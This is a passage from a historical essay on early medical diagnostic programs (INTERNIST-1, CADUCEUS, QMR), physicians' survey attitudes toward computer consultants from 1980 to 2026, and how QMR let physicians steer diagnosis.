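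Szolovits and Pauker give an example of why a diagnostic program might need those chains. One disease raises the concentration of some ion in the blood, and another lowers it. A patient with both may have a normal concentration. INTERNIST-1 scored each disease separately, so it would have deducted points from both for the missing abnormality.

A program can account for the joint effect of several diseases in two ways. Someone can record the effect of every combination in advance, but 570 diseases form 162,165 pairs, and some patients have three or more diseases. Most of those pairs would never matter, but someone would have to work out which ones did. Otherwise the program must calculate the joint effect from a model of how each disease acts on the body. The problem is common because treatment changes a patient's findings as a second disease would. Doctors often give drugs to bring an abnormal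 value back to normal, so many patients under treatment no longer match the textbook description of their illness.

Szolovits and Pauker concluded that reasoning from such models was impractical for medicine as a whole. Researchers understood few parts of the body well enough to model them with even moderate accuracy. The good models that did exist, such as those of blood circulation, needed more detailed and consistent measurements than a clinic could provide.

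The two authors also describe ABEL, a program by Ramesh Patil for disorders of the blood's acidity and salts. It had five levels of detail, from simple links between clinical conditions down to biochemistry, and was meant to use the lower levels only when a simple explanation failed. In practice, almost any unexpected finding made it go to the lowest level. This was tolerable in one small field, but CADUCEUS was meant to cover general medicine, where it would have meant a long and demanding analysis of every patient whose case differed from the textbook description.

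Myers ran into a different obstacle, a shortage of published facts about how illnesses progress and how severe they become. According to Miller, disease profiles in the knowledge base averaged 85 findings, so 570 diseases would give about 48,000 disease-finding pairs. For each pair, somebody would have had to establish when the finding appears and how severe it gets, often without published figures. Myers declined to take on this "person-century" of work. Even the simpler knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010, which makes his estimate more plausible.

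CADUCEUS therefore stalled for lack of medical knowledge and of people to enter it. Its failure is evidence that a better consultant took too much work to build in the 1980s, not that physicians would have had no use for one, since they never had the chance to reject it.

### Sixty to ninety minutes

A typical INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a physician's time, according to Miller. The physician had to translate the case into the program's fixed vocabulary, type it in, and wait while the program slowly worked through it. An account on the Stanford computer also required grant support from the National Institutes of Health, which ruled out most physicians.

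With personal computers, physicians no longer had to wait or get an account, and QMR could answer many questions in seconds. But they still had to enter all patient data by hand, in a different format and vocabulary for each program. About fifteen years after their first review of the field, Szolovits and Pauker suggested that the lack of patient data that programs could read directly might be the greatest limitation of all. They expected manual entry to continue in most places for at least another decade.

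Connecting the program to electronic patient records would help, but van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, a commentary on the 1982 paper, points out that it would not be enough. Terms in the record might only partly match terms in the program. The program would also need information that nobody had recorded. And physicians sometimes enter a finding that the patient does not have, to see how the list of diseases changes, so somebody must check their entries before any are added to the record.

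Time and access do not seem to have been the main obstacles, since QMR did not become popular even after it ran on an ordinary office computer. It found buyers, but Miller reports that sales eventually faltered, which he attributes to poor training of users. By 2016, he wrote, the commercial version was no longer on the market. Van Ginneken observed in 1999 that no large diagnostic program had come into widespread use in internal medicine. Neither slow machines nor the Greek Oracle model can fully explain this, since QMR had given up both. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994) warned developers that proving a program worked would not guarantee its acceptance, because social, cultural and financial matters counted as much as technical ones.

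### What a puzzled physician can still do

Miller writes that the team came to realise that "few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities" when they faced a difficult case. He offers this as experience and cites no study. The 1982 test gives the claim some support, since the hospital clinicians had found most of the major diagnoses on their own. So does Pople's view that physicians need help listing the possible diseases but seldom need help choosing from a good list. A doctor who has narrowed a case down to two diseases may want to know only which test would distinguish them. INTERNIST-1 could not answer just that question. The doctor had to enter the whole case and have the program start again from the findings.

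Sometimes, though, a physician really is at a loss. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch doctors, a Dutch doctor recalls a very sick woman of 60 and "not having a single clue what was going on". With her consent, the doctor put the case to a language model, which suggested a rare disease affecting the whole body. The doctor looked it up in a guidebook and found that the model was right.

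This is one remembered success, and it does not show how often the model would have been wrong. But it is close to the situation INTERNIST-1 was built for, in which a doctor has no diagnosis and the program supplies one. Even then, the doctor decided that the woman needed to go to hospital, chose to ask the model, and checked its answer. Miller's observation is a good reason to leave those decisions with the physician, but a weaker reason for a program not to offer a complete diagnosis when a physician asks for one.

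A harder problem for Miller's argument is that some physicians need help and do not know it. Myers had started the project partly for them. Van Ginneken notes that doctors who feel comfortable with a diagnosis will not consult anything, even though they may be wrong. A reference tool does not help these doctors, because they have to choose to use it, but the same was true of INTERNIST-1.

As a remedy, Van Ginneken proposed a "watchdog" program that would monitor the patient's record and alert the physician only if the physician had overlooked a probable diagnosis or held one that conflicted with the findings. The physician would still make the diagnosis, but would no longer decide when to hear from the program. Van Ginneken warned that physicians would ignore all the alerts if too many were wrong, and might rely on them too much if they were usually right.

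### Knowing the patient

Miller wrote his philosophical paper in reply to J. G. Mazoué, who had argued that people make many kinds of mistakes in diagnosis and that collecting data is a separate task from interpreting it. If so, people could collect the data and leave the diagnosis to a computer. Miller defended what both of them called the standard view, that programs can assist human diagnosticians but not replace them. In a passage he later quoted, he wrote that diagnosis includes "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story" and learning how the patient understands the illness. He concluded that society should treat computer diagnosis only as an adjunct to the clinician's skill.

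The disagreement is about whether collecting data can be separated from making a diagnosis, and Miller has the stronger argument that it can't. Physicians choose their questions based on what they already suspect. In Pople's leptospirosis case, a doctor who suspected an infection from animals would have asked the patient more about the rabbits, and the answers would have strengthened or weakened that suspicion. Someone who collected data without any diagnosis in mind would not know which of the many possible questions to ask.

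INTERNIST-1, like a physician, chose its questions according to the diseases it was considering, so this way of working does not prove that a person must do the reasoning. The program was at a disadvantage because it could not examine the patient and could hardly record the order of events. Myers conceded that QMR did not handle the course of an illness over time satisfactorily either, but with QMR the physician was in charge of the diagnosis and could allow for what the program had missed.

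Some diagnostic programs succeeded without a physician guiding them through the case. In his 1994 review, Miller disputed the complaint that nobody used diagnostic programs. He wrote that no single program was in widespread use, but that such programs in general had become ubiquitous. He also distinguished programs that attempted general diagnosis from specialised ones, such as those that interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). An electrocardiogram program receives the whole recording directly from the equipment, so it has the same tracing a physician would read. This suggests that the physician's advantage in knowing the patient depends on the task and on how much information the program receives, so it could shrink as programs receive more.

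Part of the argument applies even to a program that has all the findings. How certain a doctor must be before acting depends on what will happen if the doctor is wrong. It may be right to treat a dangerous infection on suspicion, while major surgery requires much more certainty. Szolovits and Pauker point out that physicians often act before they have considered all the evidence, and that the patient's response to treatment then becomes evidence too. They say that programs like INTERNIST-1 had either arbitrary rules or none for deciding when a diagnosis was certain enough. INTERNIST-1 required the same 90-point lead for every disease, whether it was harmless or deadly. A better program could use different thresholds, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and for many tests and treatments the patient ought to take part in that decision.

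Miller also argued that existing programs were not yet reliable enough to replace people. That was a reasonable judgment in 1990, but it could go out of date, unlike his point about the patient's life story.

### Keeping the knowledge base

By the early 1980s the team had come to regard the knowledge base as the most valuable thing they had made. They had originally set out to build a consultant, and the knowledge base was a means to that end. Miller describes QMR as an answer to the new question of how the existing knowledge base could help physicians with the problems they commonly met.

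The knowledge base was valuable partly because it aged slowly. New drugs can change the best treatment for a disease within a few years, but an untreated disease keeps producing much the same symptoms. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of the known findings of a typical disease change each year. At 2 per cent, a profile of 85 findings would need fewer than two changes a year, and about four-fifths of it would remain unchanged after a decade. The reasoning procedures did not last as long. The team abandoned its first one after about a year, and other researchers later tried to reformulate the knowledge base in strictly probabilistic terms.

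A study also suggested that people other than Myers could maintain and extend the knowledge base if they followed the same method. In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse, a physician on the QMR project, and her colleagues asked clinical experts at seven distant sites to write a profile of perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. The experts all started from the same 109 articles and used the same software, and their profiles were remarkably similar.

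This is a good argument for saving the knowledge base but a weak one against consultation programs, since INTERNIST-1 had used the same facts. It also depends on people being able to read an expert system's knowledge separately from the procedure that uses it. Van Ginneken describes how the labour of maintaining knowledge bases led researchers to neural networks, which learn from examples. Several did as well as experts. In medical diagnosis, however, the results were unsatisfactory, because the networks were "black boxes" that gave physicians no insight into the reasons for an answer. Learning from examples avoided the labour that had exhausted Myers, but it did not produce a knowledge base that physicians could consult.

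### Van Ginneken's paradox

Van Ginneken described a paradox caused by gaps in a program's knowledge. Physicians who can tell that the knowledge base covers their problem do not need the program to identify it, while those who cannot tell do not know how far to trust the program.

The developers had avoided the difficulty in 1982 by testing only cases that the program covered, in fairness to the program. Van Ginneken replied that a test should also be fair to the user. If a disease does not appear in the program's answer, the physician cannot immediately tell whether the program rejected it or had no information about it. INTERNIST-1 could not warn the physician, because it had no record of the diseases it lacked.

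Books also have gaps, but nobody calls them dangerous for that reason. A doctor who looks up leptospirosis in a textbook and finds no entry learns that the book does not cover it. The paradox is therefore much less serious for a program that physicians use to look things up. Books are arranged by disease, however, while a physician starts with findings, and a printed book that listed every disease again under every finding would be unmanageably repetitive. A computer can rearrange the same facts to suit the question. For this reason, Van Ginneken thought the future lay in an "intelligent" reference source, combined with the watchdog.

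The paradox is too strong as a general argument against consultation programs, because it would also rule out referrals to specialists. A family doctor who refers a patient to a liver specialist cannot be certain that the trouble is in the liver, yet the referral is worthwhile. Specialists can say that a case is outside their field, and the doctor has some idea of how often they are right. Physicians could come to trust a program in the same way if somebody tested it on every patient who came along, including those with diseases it did not cover. They would then know how often it failed, though not whether it was failing in the case in front of them. Covering more diseases would make failures rarer, but Van Ginneken thought complete coverage unrealistic. Physicians would therefore still need some way to check an answer, as the Dutch doctor did with the guidebook.

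### Whether any program was a Greek oracle

The name "Greek Oracle" suits the way INTERNIST-1 ran a consultation, but its developers planned a more cooperative successor. In a summary of the CADUCEUS project on Grantome, a database of research grants, the applicants proposed to explore "various modes of cooperative human/machine problem solving". They planned to evaluate the program's accuracy, its explanations and its acceptability to different users, and then to distribute it to practising physicians. The publications listed under the same grant include a 1985 paper by Michael First, L. J. Soffer and Miller on using the knowledge base as an electronic textbook. Work on the better consultant therefore overlapped with work on the reference tool.

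Miller describes three levels of use for QMR, from an electronic textbook up to a consultant at the level of INTERNIST-1. Physicians could still use it as an oracle, by entering a whole case and asking for a diagnosis, but the developers no longer thought this should be the main way to use the program.

Miller later used the word "oracle" for a somewhat different complaint, that the program was separate from the patient's record and the doctor's routine. The subtitle of a lecture by Miller, in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, describes a move from "Standalone 'Oracles'" to assistance within the clinical workflow. Better hospital computer systems could correct this separation without giving the physician any more control over the diagnosis.

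## What physicians said they wanted

Miller and Masarie wrote in 1990 that the Greek Oracle model had contributed to physicians' lack of interest in diagnostic programs. Researchers outside Pittsburgh had been surveying physicians about computers since the 1960s, so their results can help check this claim.

*An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) summarises conflicting early results. Mayne and colleagues found in 1968 that physicians had little interest or faith in computers. Startsman and Robinson reported supportive attitudes in 1972. Melhorn and colleagues repeated that survey in 1979 with almost identical results, but noted that physicians might be reluctant to accept computers in clinical work. These researchers had asked about medical computing in general, whereas Teach and Shortliffe wanted to know what physicians would require of a program that advised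 them about patients.

### The Stanford survey of 1980

Shortliffe belonged to the Stanford University group behind MYCIN. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology, joined the group in the summer of 1980. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by the MYCIN group, describes how they came to run the survey. Throughout the 1970s they had been convinced that physicians would accept a program only if it could explain its advice, but they had only intuition to support this. In August 1980 Stanford held a two-day tutorial on artificial intelligence in medicine, and the local physicians who signed up could also fill in a questionnaire.

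Eighty-five of the physicians who had registered replied, or 90 per cent. For comparison, Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated community physicians who had not registered, and 61 replied. About half of the 146 respondents worked in academic medicine or were still in training, and the rest were in private practice. Nearly half had no experience with computers.

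The questionnaire had three scales:

- The acceptance scale listed eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to standing in for physicians in areas that had too few of them.
- The expectation scale had 17 statements about how consultation programs would affect medicine, nearly all of them unwelcome effects.
- The demand scale had 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do.

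On the expectation and demand scales, physicians marked each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe converted the answers to ratings between −2 and +2. A positive rating on the demand scale means physicians thought the ability important, while a positive rating on the expectation scale means they thought the effect unlikely. For example, the statement that programs would reduce the need for specialists has an expectation rating of 0.99, so most physicians did not expect this.

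### What they demanded

The table gives the physicians' average rating for each demand, with the standard deviation, which measures how widely their answers varied.

| A consultation program should … | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
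| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to the voice, without typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
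| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Physicians rated the ability to explain decisions highest on average, and their ratings of it varied the least. INTERNIST-1 did badly by this measure because it did not explain its questions.

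Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept an imperfect program if it performed as well as a human expert, could explain itself and was easy to work with. They may be right, but the ratings are weak evidence. Physicians rated the statement that a program should *never* make an incorrect diagnosis, which they could reject as impossible while still caring a great deal about accuracy. No statement covered how many mistakes would be too many. The standard deviation of 1.31 is also too large for every physician to have been neutral or opposed, so some did want a program that was never wrong.

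The physicians objected most to letting a program become the standard for acceptable practice. They also did not want to learn less medicine because a program was available. They expected to remain responsible for the patient and to know enough to judge the program's advice.

### What they feared

Only three of the 17 effects had negative ratings, meaning that physicians thought them more likely than not. These were greater government control of medical practice (−0.26), patients blaming the program for errors (−0.23) and higher costs (−0.14). Opinion on threats to privacy was almost evenly balanced, at 0.02.

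The survey gave little support to some observers' suggestion that physicians opposed these programs because they feared for their jobs and prestige. Physicians doubted that programs would damage their self-image (0.32) or their image among patients (0.45), and doubted even more that programs would force them to think like a computer (0.73). They were most confident that programs would not waste their time (1.05).

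The physicians' confidence is surprising, because INTERNIST-1 and other programs of the day took a long time to use. The MYCIN group admitted that a physician might need half an hour or an hour to get advice from their program, and called this clearly unacceptable. The physicians in the survey were evidently rating an imagined program, and might have answered differently after using a real one.

### Differences between physicians

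On average, the physicians accepted 5.5 of the eight uses of computers. Those in internal medicine, paediatrics, and family or general practice averaged 6.0, while surgeons, obstetricians and anaesthetists averaged 4.4. Specialty was the only characteristic that significantly affected acceptance. INTERNIST-1 and QMR were both built for internal medicine, one of the specialties most willing to accept computers.

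Expectations varied more, averaging 0.55 among academic physicians and 0.64 among those in training, but only 0.22 among those in private practice. Teach and Shortliffe describe the private practitioners as slightly negative, although 0.22 is positive on their scale. They found the difference worrying because most American physicians were in private practice, and many of the research programs were meant for them. Physicians who knew more about computers were more optimistic, as were those who had signed up for the tutorial.

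Physicians wanted much the same things from a program whatever their specialty, type of practice or level of experience, so developers would not have needed separate versions for academics and private practitioners.

### The effect of the tutorial

The tutorial's speakers were 15 physicians and computer scientists who were developing consultation programs. Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their self-reported knowledge of computing had risen sharply, from an average of 15.0 to 25.5, but they were no more willing to accept computers, and their expectations were about the same. Of their attitudes, only their demands changed significantly, rising from an average of 0.44 to 0.72. The order of importance did not change.

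Teach and Shortliffe had worried that hearing researchers discuss the unsolved problems would put physicians off. Instead, the participants raised their standards. Teach and Shortliffe took this to mean that physicians would not use a program that failed to meet their demands, however accurate it was. But half of the participants did not answer the second time, and they may have been the less enthusiastic half.

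### How far to trust the answers

All the physicians worked at or near one medical centre, and more than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Of those who were sent the questionnaire by post, 59 per cent never returned it. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, but in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. However, they had found that people who avoided the course had lower expectations, which is a reason to expect a different result.

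The physicians could also rate only the statements they were given. Teach and Shortliffe drew these from design issues that medical computing experts were then discussing, including explanation, which the Stanford group already believed in. Physicians rated explanation highly when asked about it, but they might not have suggested it themselves.

Most importantly, the survey recorded only what physicians said they wanted. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey list seven things that developers should demonstrate about a consultation program. These include that physicians return to it when they are free not to, and that they follow its advice or otherwise change their practice, neither of which a questionnaire can establish.

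### Surveys of physicians who had computers

Later researchers surveyed physicians who had computers at work. In *Why doctors don't use computers*, Anderson and colleagues (1986) studied 148 medical students, 141 residents (physicians in specialist training) and 644 practising physicians. These groups recognised that computers could improve patient care, but they had worries similar to those at Stanford about control by government and hospitals, threats to privacy, and legal and ethical problems. Practising physicians were more concerned than students and residents about how computers might affect their professional role.

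Anderson and colleagues found that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital information system. This makes the Stanford answers more informative, since attitudes seem to have some bearing on use. But an information system mainly stores and retrieves records, and a physician who is happy to look up a blood test on a computer may still not want a diagnosis from one.

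It is less clear whether using computers improves physicians' opinion of them. *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers* reports a postal survey of 846 senior hospital doctors, of whom 471 replied. Non-users had more negative attitudes than users. Using computers may have improved doctors' attitudes, or doctors who disliked computers may have avoided them. Anderson and colleagues found that attitudes were somewhat independent of earlier computer experience, which is a reason to doubt that experience alone explains the difference.

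The most relevant of these surveys is from LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, where physicians had long worked with HELP, a medical advice program that the hospital had developed over 20 years. HELP collected data from the laboratory, the intensive care unit and the nurses' notes, checked them continuously, and warned physicians of problems such as a dangerous combination of drugs. *Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System* (Gardner and Lundsgaarde, 1994) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to the hospital's 360 attending physicians in 1989, which 246 of them (68 per cent) returned.

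These physicians found computerised decision support useful. They were not concerned that it would reduce their power to make decisions or increase their legal liability, but they were more worried about outsiders monitoring their work. The paper's abstract plays this down, but its results show that the physicians were much more concerned about monitoring than the nurses were. Age, specialty and general computer experience did not predict satisfaction, but routine users of HELP were more satisfied than occasional users.

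When Gardner and Lundsgaarde asked the physicians to rank HELP's features, 132 ranked looking up laboratory results first, while only 20 ranked drug warnings first. Even at a hospital known for its expert system, physicians valued the computer most as a quick way to find a fact. But drug warnings still came second overall, ahead of vital signs. HELP issued these warnings automatically, much like the "watchdog" that van Ginneken later proposed.

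The results are probably biased somewhat in HELP's favor. Gardner was one of its developers, and the physicians' names were on their questionnaires so that the researchers could send reminders. Still, seven physicians volunteered compliments and 16 wrote that they used computers too little to give educated answers, which suggests they felt free to be frank.

### Physicians on AI in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has surveyed them about AI since 2023. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) had 1,692 respondents. "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI.

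The AMA announced in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), that 81 per cent of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023. The 81 per cent includes the 9 per cent of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who reported at least one use was 72 per cent, still nearly double the 2023 figure.

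Physicians used AI more often to look things up than to diagnose:

| Use of AI in the practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll by Doximity, an online network for physicians. More than half of the physicians said they used AI daily, and their use was spreading from administrative work to clinical tasks such as searching the medical literature.

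Among physicians who thought a use relevant to their practice, 70 per cent were using AI for summaries of research or expected to start by the end of 2026, compared with 45 per cent for help with diagnosis. These figures suggest that physicians have chosen the reference tool over the consultant, but the categories overlap, because a physician who asks for a summary of research on jaundice and joint pain may have a particular patient in mind. The lower figure for diagnosis may also reflect what hospitals provide and permit, since physicians expected diagnosis to be one of the areas where AI would help most.

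The AMA's official position is that AI should "enhance — not replace — physicians", as its chief executive, John Whyte, said in a statement that DOTmed published with the survey results. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the association released a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care. But an association of physicians has an obvious interest in saying so, and the survey's respondents were not directly asked to choose between an aid and a replacement.

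Some of the answers bear on that choice indirectly. Eighty-five per cent of physicians wanted to be consulted about or responsible for the adoption of AI in their practice. When the AMA asked about patients using AI for second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan, 40 per cent of physicians wanted this rarely or never, while 37 per cent wanted it sometimes or definitely. Seventy per cent thought AI could ease burnout by taking over some clinical tasks. At Stanford in 1980, physicians had been less willing to accept programs that automated their traditional work. Today's physicians seem ready to hand over some tasks, but they want a say in which ones.

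Their worries have changed too. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, and 28 per cent had the same concern about their own skills. Respondents ranked clear rules on legal liability first among regulations that would increase their trust. When the AMA asked what would help them adopt AI, 88 per cent said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and effectiveness. Explanation was the leading demand in 1980, but it is not among the top requirements the AMA lists. The AMA asked different questions, so this does not prove that physicians have stopped caring about explanations, but they may now be more willing to rely on somebody else's tests.

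Patients appear to be more relaxed about AI than their doctors are. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients in a Gallup poll were more open to AI taking part in decisions about their care than health professionals assumed. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) adds that patients' comfort depended on a human still overseeing the AI.

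### Whether the surveys support QMR's design

The surveys support parts of QMR's design. Physicians wanted a program they could use at any time and place, which the move to personal computers made much easier. They also preferred programs that would help them to programs that would replace them. Teach and Shortliffe noted that physicians had quickly accepted the CT scanner, which gave them better information and left them in charge of the patient's care, but had resisted computers that took a patient's history, even though these were accurate and reliable. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that physicians saw these computers as a threat to something they had always done themselves.

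However, the demand for explanations does not clearly favour a reference tool. Only a program that reaches conclusions can explain them, so physicians who asked for explanations must have had a consultant in mind. Developers could satisfy them by building a consultant that justified its advice, which Stanford worked on, or by leaving more of the conclusions to the physician, as Pittsburgh did with QMR.

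Teach and Shortliffe thought physicians would reject "a system that dogmatically offers advice", however accurate. They said physicians seemed to want one that "functions as much like a human consultant as possible". A human consultant asks the questions and reaches a diagnosis, as INTERNIST-1 did, but can also explain the diagnosis and discuss the physician's doubts. If physicians wanted this, the problem with INTERNIST-1 was that it was a poor consultant, and Pople was right to try to build a better one.

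Even this goes somewhat beyond the data. None of the statements on the demand scale mentioned dogmatic advice or a human consultant. The closest one, that a program should simulate physicians' thought processes, had a modest rating of 0.64. None of the 32 statements about expectations and demands addressed who should control the conversation, so the survey provides little evidence on the main difference between the Greek Oracle model and QMR.

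A program can explain its reasoning without letting the physician direct the consultation, as MYCIN did. A physician could ask MYCIN why it requested a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. But MYCIN chose all the questions, and the physician had to wait for it to ask about a crucial fact. Its developers designed it this way because a program that asks specific questions needs to interpret only one- or two-word answers. They later considered this design a poor choice for users.

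For their next program, ONCOCIN, they did the reverse. ONCOCIN helped physicians give chemotherapy to cancer patients under experimental treatment plans. The physician filled in a form on the screen in any order and could leave most of it blank. This took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form that the physician had to complete anyway. ONCOCIN then recommended a treatment, which the physician could accept or change. It let physicians control the conversation while still advising them, so QMR was not the only alternative to the Greek Oracle model.

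The surveys also cast doubt on the claim that the Greek Oracle model put physicians off. Physicians in 1980 were broadly in favour of consultation programs, and their main fears were about government, patients and money. A reference tool would do little to calm a physician who expected the government to use computers to control medical practice. Shortliffe and Clancey suggest another reason for the lack of interest, which is that an individual physician may not believe that he or she needs help, even if studies show that physicians in general make mistakes. The MYCIN group thought most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and would have little reason to ask a program.

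### Whether the surveys led to the change

The Stanford survey probably did not cause the move to QMR. Miller does not cite it in his 2010 history, where he traces QMR to printing the knowledge base for Myers. In 1984, more than two years after the survey appeared, Miller still expected CADUCEUS to reach ordinary physicians, and the plans for it included evaluating its explanations. The Pittsburgh team thus shared some of Stanford's concerns, but at that stage took them as reasons to improve the consultant.

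The MYCIN group at Stanford drew the same conclusion from its own survey, which it cited as the reason for continuing its research on explanation. Shortliffe and Clancey pointed out that four of the six highest-rated demands were problems for artificial intelligence: explaining decisions, understanding medical knowledge, learning from experts and showing common sense. They saw this as an argument for more research on intelligent programs. They also reprint a reply to a critic of AI in which Shortliffe and a colleague, Buchanan, called the textbook a well-accepted tool but a static one, because it could not adapt its knowledge to a particular patient.

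The survey does not seem to have guided ONCOCIN's design either. Work on ONCOCIN began in July 1979, a year before the tutorial, and physicians started using it in May 1981. Its developers could have seen the survey results before finishing the system, but they say they gave physicians control to preserve the freedom of the paper form. They had also interviewed the clinic's cancer specialists and learned from the problems with MYCIN.

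The survey may have influenced later arguments for the change. *Testing Reality*, an editorial on introducing decision-support programs to physicians, cited it in 1989, shortly before Miller and Masarie published their editorial. By then QMR had existed for several years.

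## How Quick Medical Reference let the physician steer

QMR kept the medical facts in INTERNIST-1, including the disease profiles, the links between diseases and the scores that Myers and his students had assigned, but Miller and his colleagues rebuilt the way physicians interacted with the program. An INTERNIST-1 consultation always began with a full description of the patient, and the program then chose the next step. With QMR, a physician could begin with one finding, a suspected disease or a whole case, and then choose what to ask about it. Van Ginneken writes that the developers knew clinicians wanted a consultant who would answer directed questions and fill the gaps in their reasoning.

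### From printouts to a personal computer

To produce the monthly printout that led to QMR, Miller had to transfer the knowledge base from Stanford to Carnegie Mellon, send it at a lower speed to a machine at Pittsburgh, and print it there. Myers could read the contents only in the order they were printed, until Miller put the files on a personal computer.

*QUICK (QUick Index to Caduceus Knowledge)* (Soffer and Miller, 1985) presented the knowledge base as an electronic textbook of medicine. The name refers to CADUCEUS, the improved consultant that Pople was still trying to build. The faster IBM PC-AT and a new programming environment then allowed Miller to add diagnostic functions to the textbook.

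By June 1986 the team had distributed the knowledge base in its new form to more than 20 other academic medical institutions, according to the annual report on the shared computer that ran INTERNIST-1 (Stanford University, 1986). The developers had not yet given up on a consultant. In the same report, they still described their main objective as a "high-level computer diagnostic program" for complex problems, and they were building the consultant into QMR. The part that would question the physician was "the main remaining task".

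They had very little money for this work. Two grants from the National Institutes of Health, totaling about $2.5 million since 1980, had ended that March. The report lists the project as unfunded, although Miller had a personal research award of about $55,000 for the year. The consultant was still unfinished, though the textbook was already in use.

Three years later, *Use of the Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Program* (Miller and Masarie, 1989) described a program with three levels: an electronic textbook, a kind of spreadsheet for combining simple diagnostic ideas, and an expert consultant.

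### The electronic textbook

At the first level, a physician typed in a disease or a finding, and within seconds QMR displayed the relevant part of the knowledge base, sorted to suit the question. Miller's examples include asking which diseases predispose a patient to a heart attack and which have findings that closely resemble those of gout. A physician who suspected lupus could ask which findings from the history and physical examination would best confirm it.

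QMR could answer these questions from the numbers and links already in the profiles. The table shows what similar questions would retrieve from the profile of alcoholic hepatitis that the developers published in 1982.

| Question | What the program sorts by | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings are most common? | Frequency | Slow clearance of a test dye by the liver; two kinds of inflammation seen on biopsy (all 5) |
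| Which findings suggest the disease most strongly? | Evoking strength | Mallory bodies and one kind of inflammation, both seen on biopsy (both 3) |
| Which findings from the history and examination suggest it most strongly? | Evoking strength, leaving out tests | Recent drinking, chronic alcoholism, tenderness under the right ribs, spider angiomata (all 2) |
| What can the disease cause? | Links marked "causes" | High pressure in the liver's veins, hepatic encephalopathy, kidney failure |

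The three most common findings would be little help to a doctor at the bedside, since each requires a dye test or a biopsy. The four findings from the history and examination are more practical, but none has an evoking strength above 2, so the doctor would also learn that an examination alone is unlikely to settle the diagnosis.

QMR could also invert the profiles, so that a physician who entered a finding got a list of the diseases that cause it. Miller and Masarie report about 600 diseases, with an average of 85 findings each, and over 4,250 different findings, which works out to an average of about 12 diseases per finding. The lists for common findings such as fever must have been far longer.

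### Starting from a few findings

The second level combined pieces of the knowledge base. Its Relationships function took a small number of findings that concerned the physician and searched for the disease, or the set of closely related diseases, that fitted them best. Miller gives an example with four findings:

- fever;
- a systolic murmur, an extra sound as the heart contracts, heard at the left edge of the breastbone;
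- a slightly enlarged spleen;
- a hematocrit below 35, which means that red cells make up less than 35 per cent of the blood.

QMR quickly produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's inner lining and valves, which can cause all four findings. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukemia, a cancer of the blood, and the combination of rheumatoid arthritis, Felty's syndrome and anemia of chronic disease. Felty's syndrome is a complication of rheumatoid arthritis that enlarges the spleen, and the anemia would explain the low hematocrit.

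INTERNIST-1 could not have started with that combination, because it used the links between diseases only after it had concluded that the patient had one of them. The Relationships function considered related diseases together from the outset, which is practical only if the program ignores combinations of unrelated diseases. Six hundred diseases form 179,700 pairs, but because each disease has an average of eight associated disorders, at most 4,800 of those pairs are linked. Sets like the one in the example, with one disease and two of its associated disorders, add about 16,800 combinations. A 1980s personal computer could search that many quickly.

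A physician can't investigate 135 possibilities and has to shorten the list. A physician who knows that the patient has had swollen joints for ten years will take arthritis more seriously, and one who knows of a recent dental operation will look harder at endocarditis. QMR displayed the list and left the next step to the physician. INTERNIST-1 also drew up a long list of diseases, but it displayed only the leading candidates and went straight on to its own questions.

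### Testing a suspected diagnosis

A physician who already had a diagnosis in mind could ask QMR to critique it. The physician entered the patient's findings and named the disease, and the program compared the findings with the disease's profile. It returned three ranked lists:

- findings that the patient had and the disease explained;
- findings that the disease would lead a physician to expect but the patient did not have;
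- findings not yet mentioned that would be good next steps towards confirming the diagnosis.

INTERNIST-1 had kept similar lists for every disease it considered and used them to calculate scores and choose questions. QMR let the physician name any disease and read its lists.

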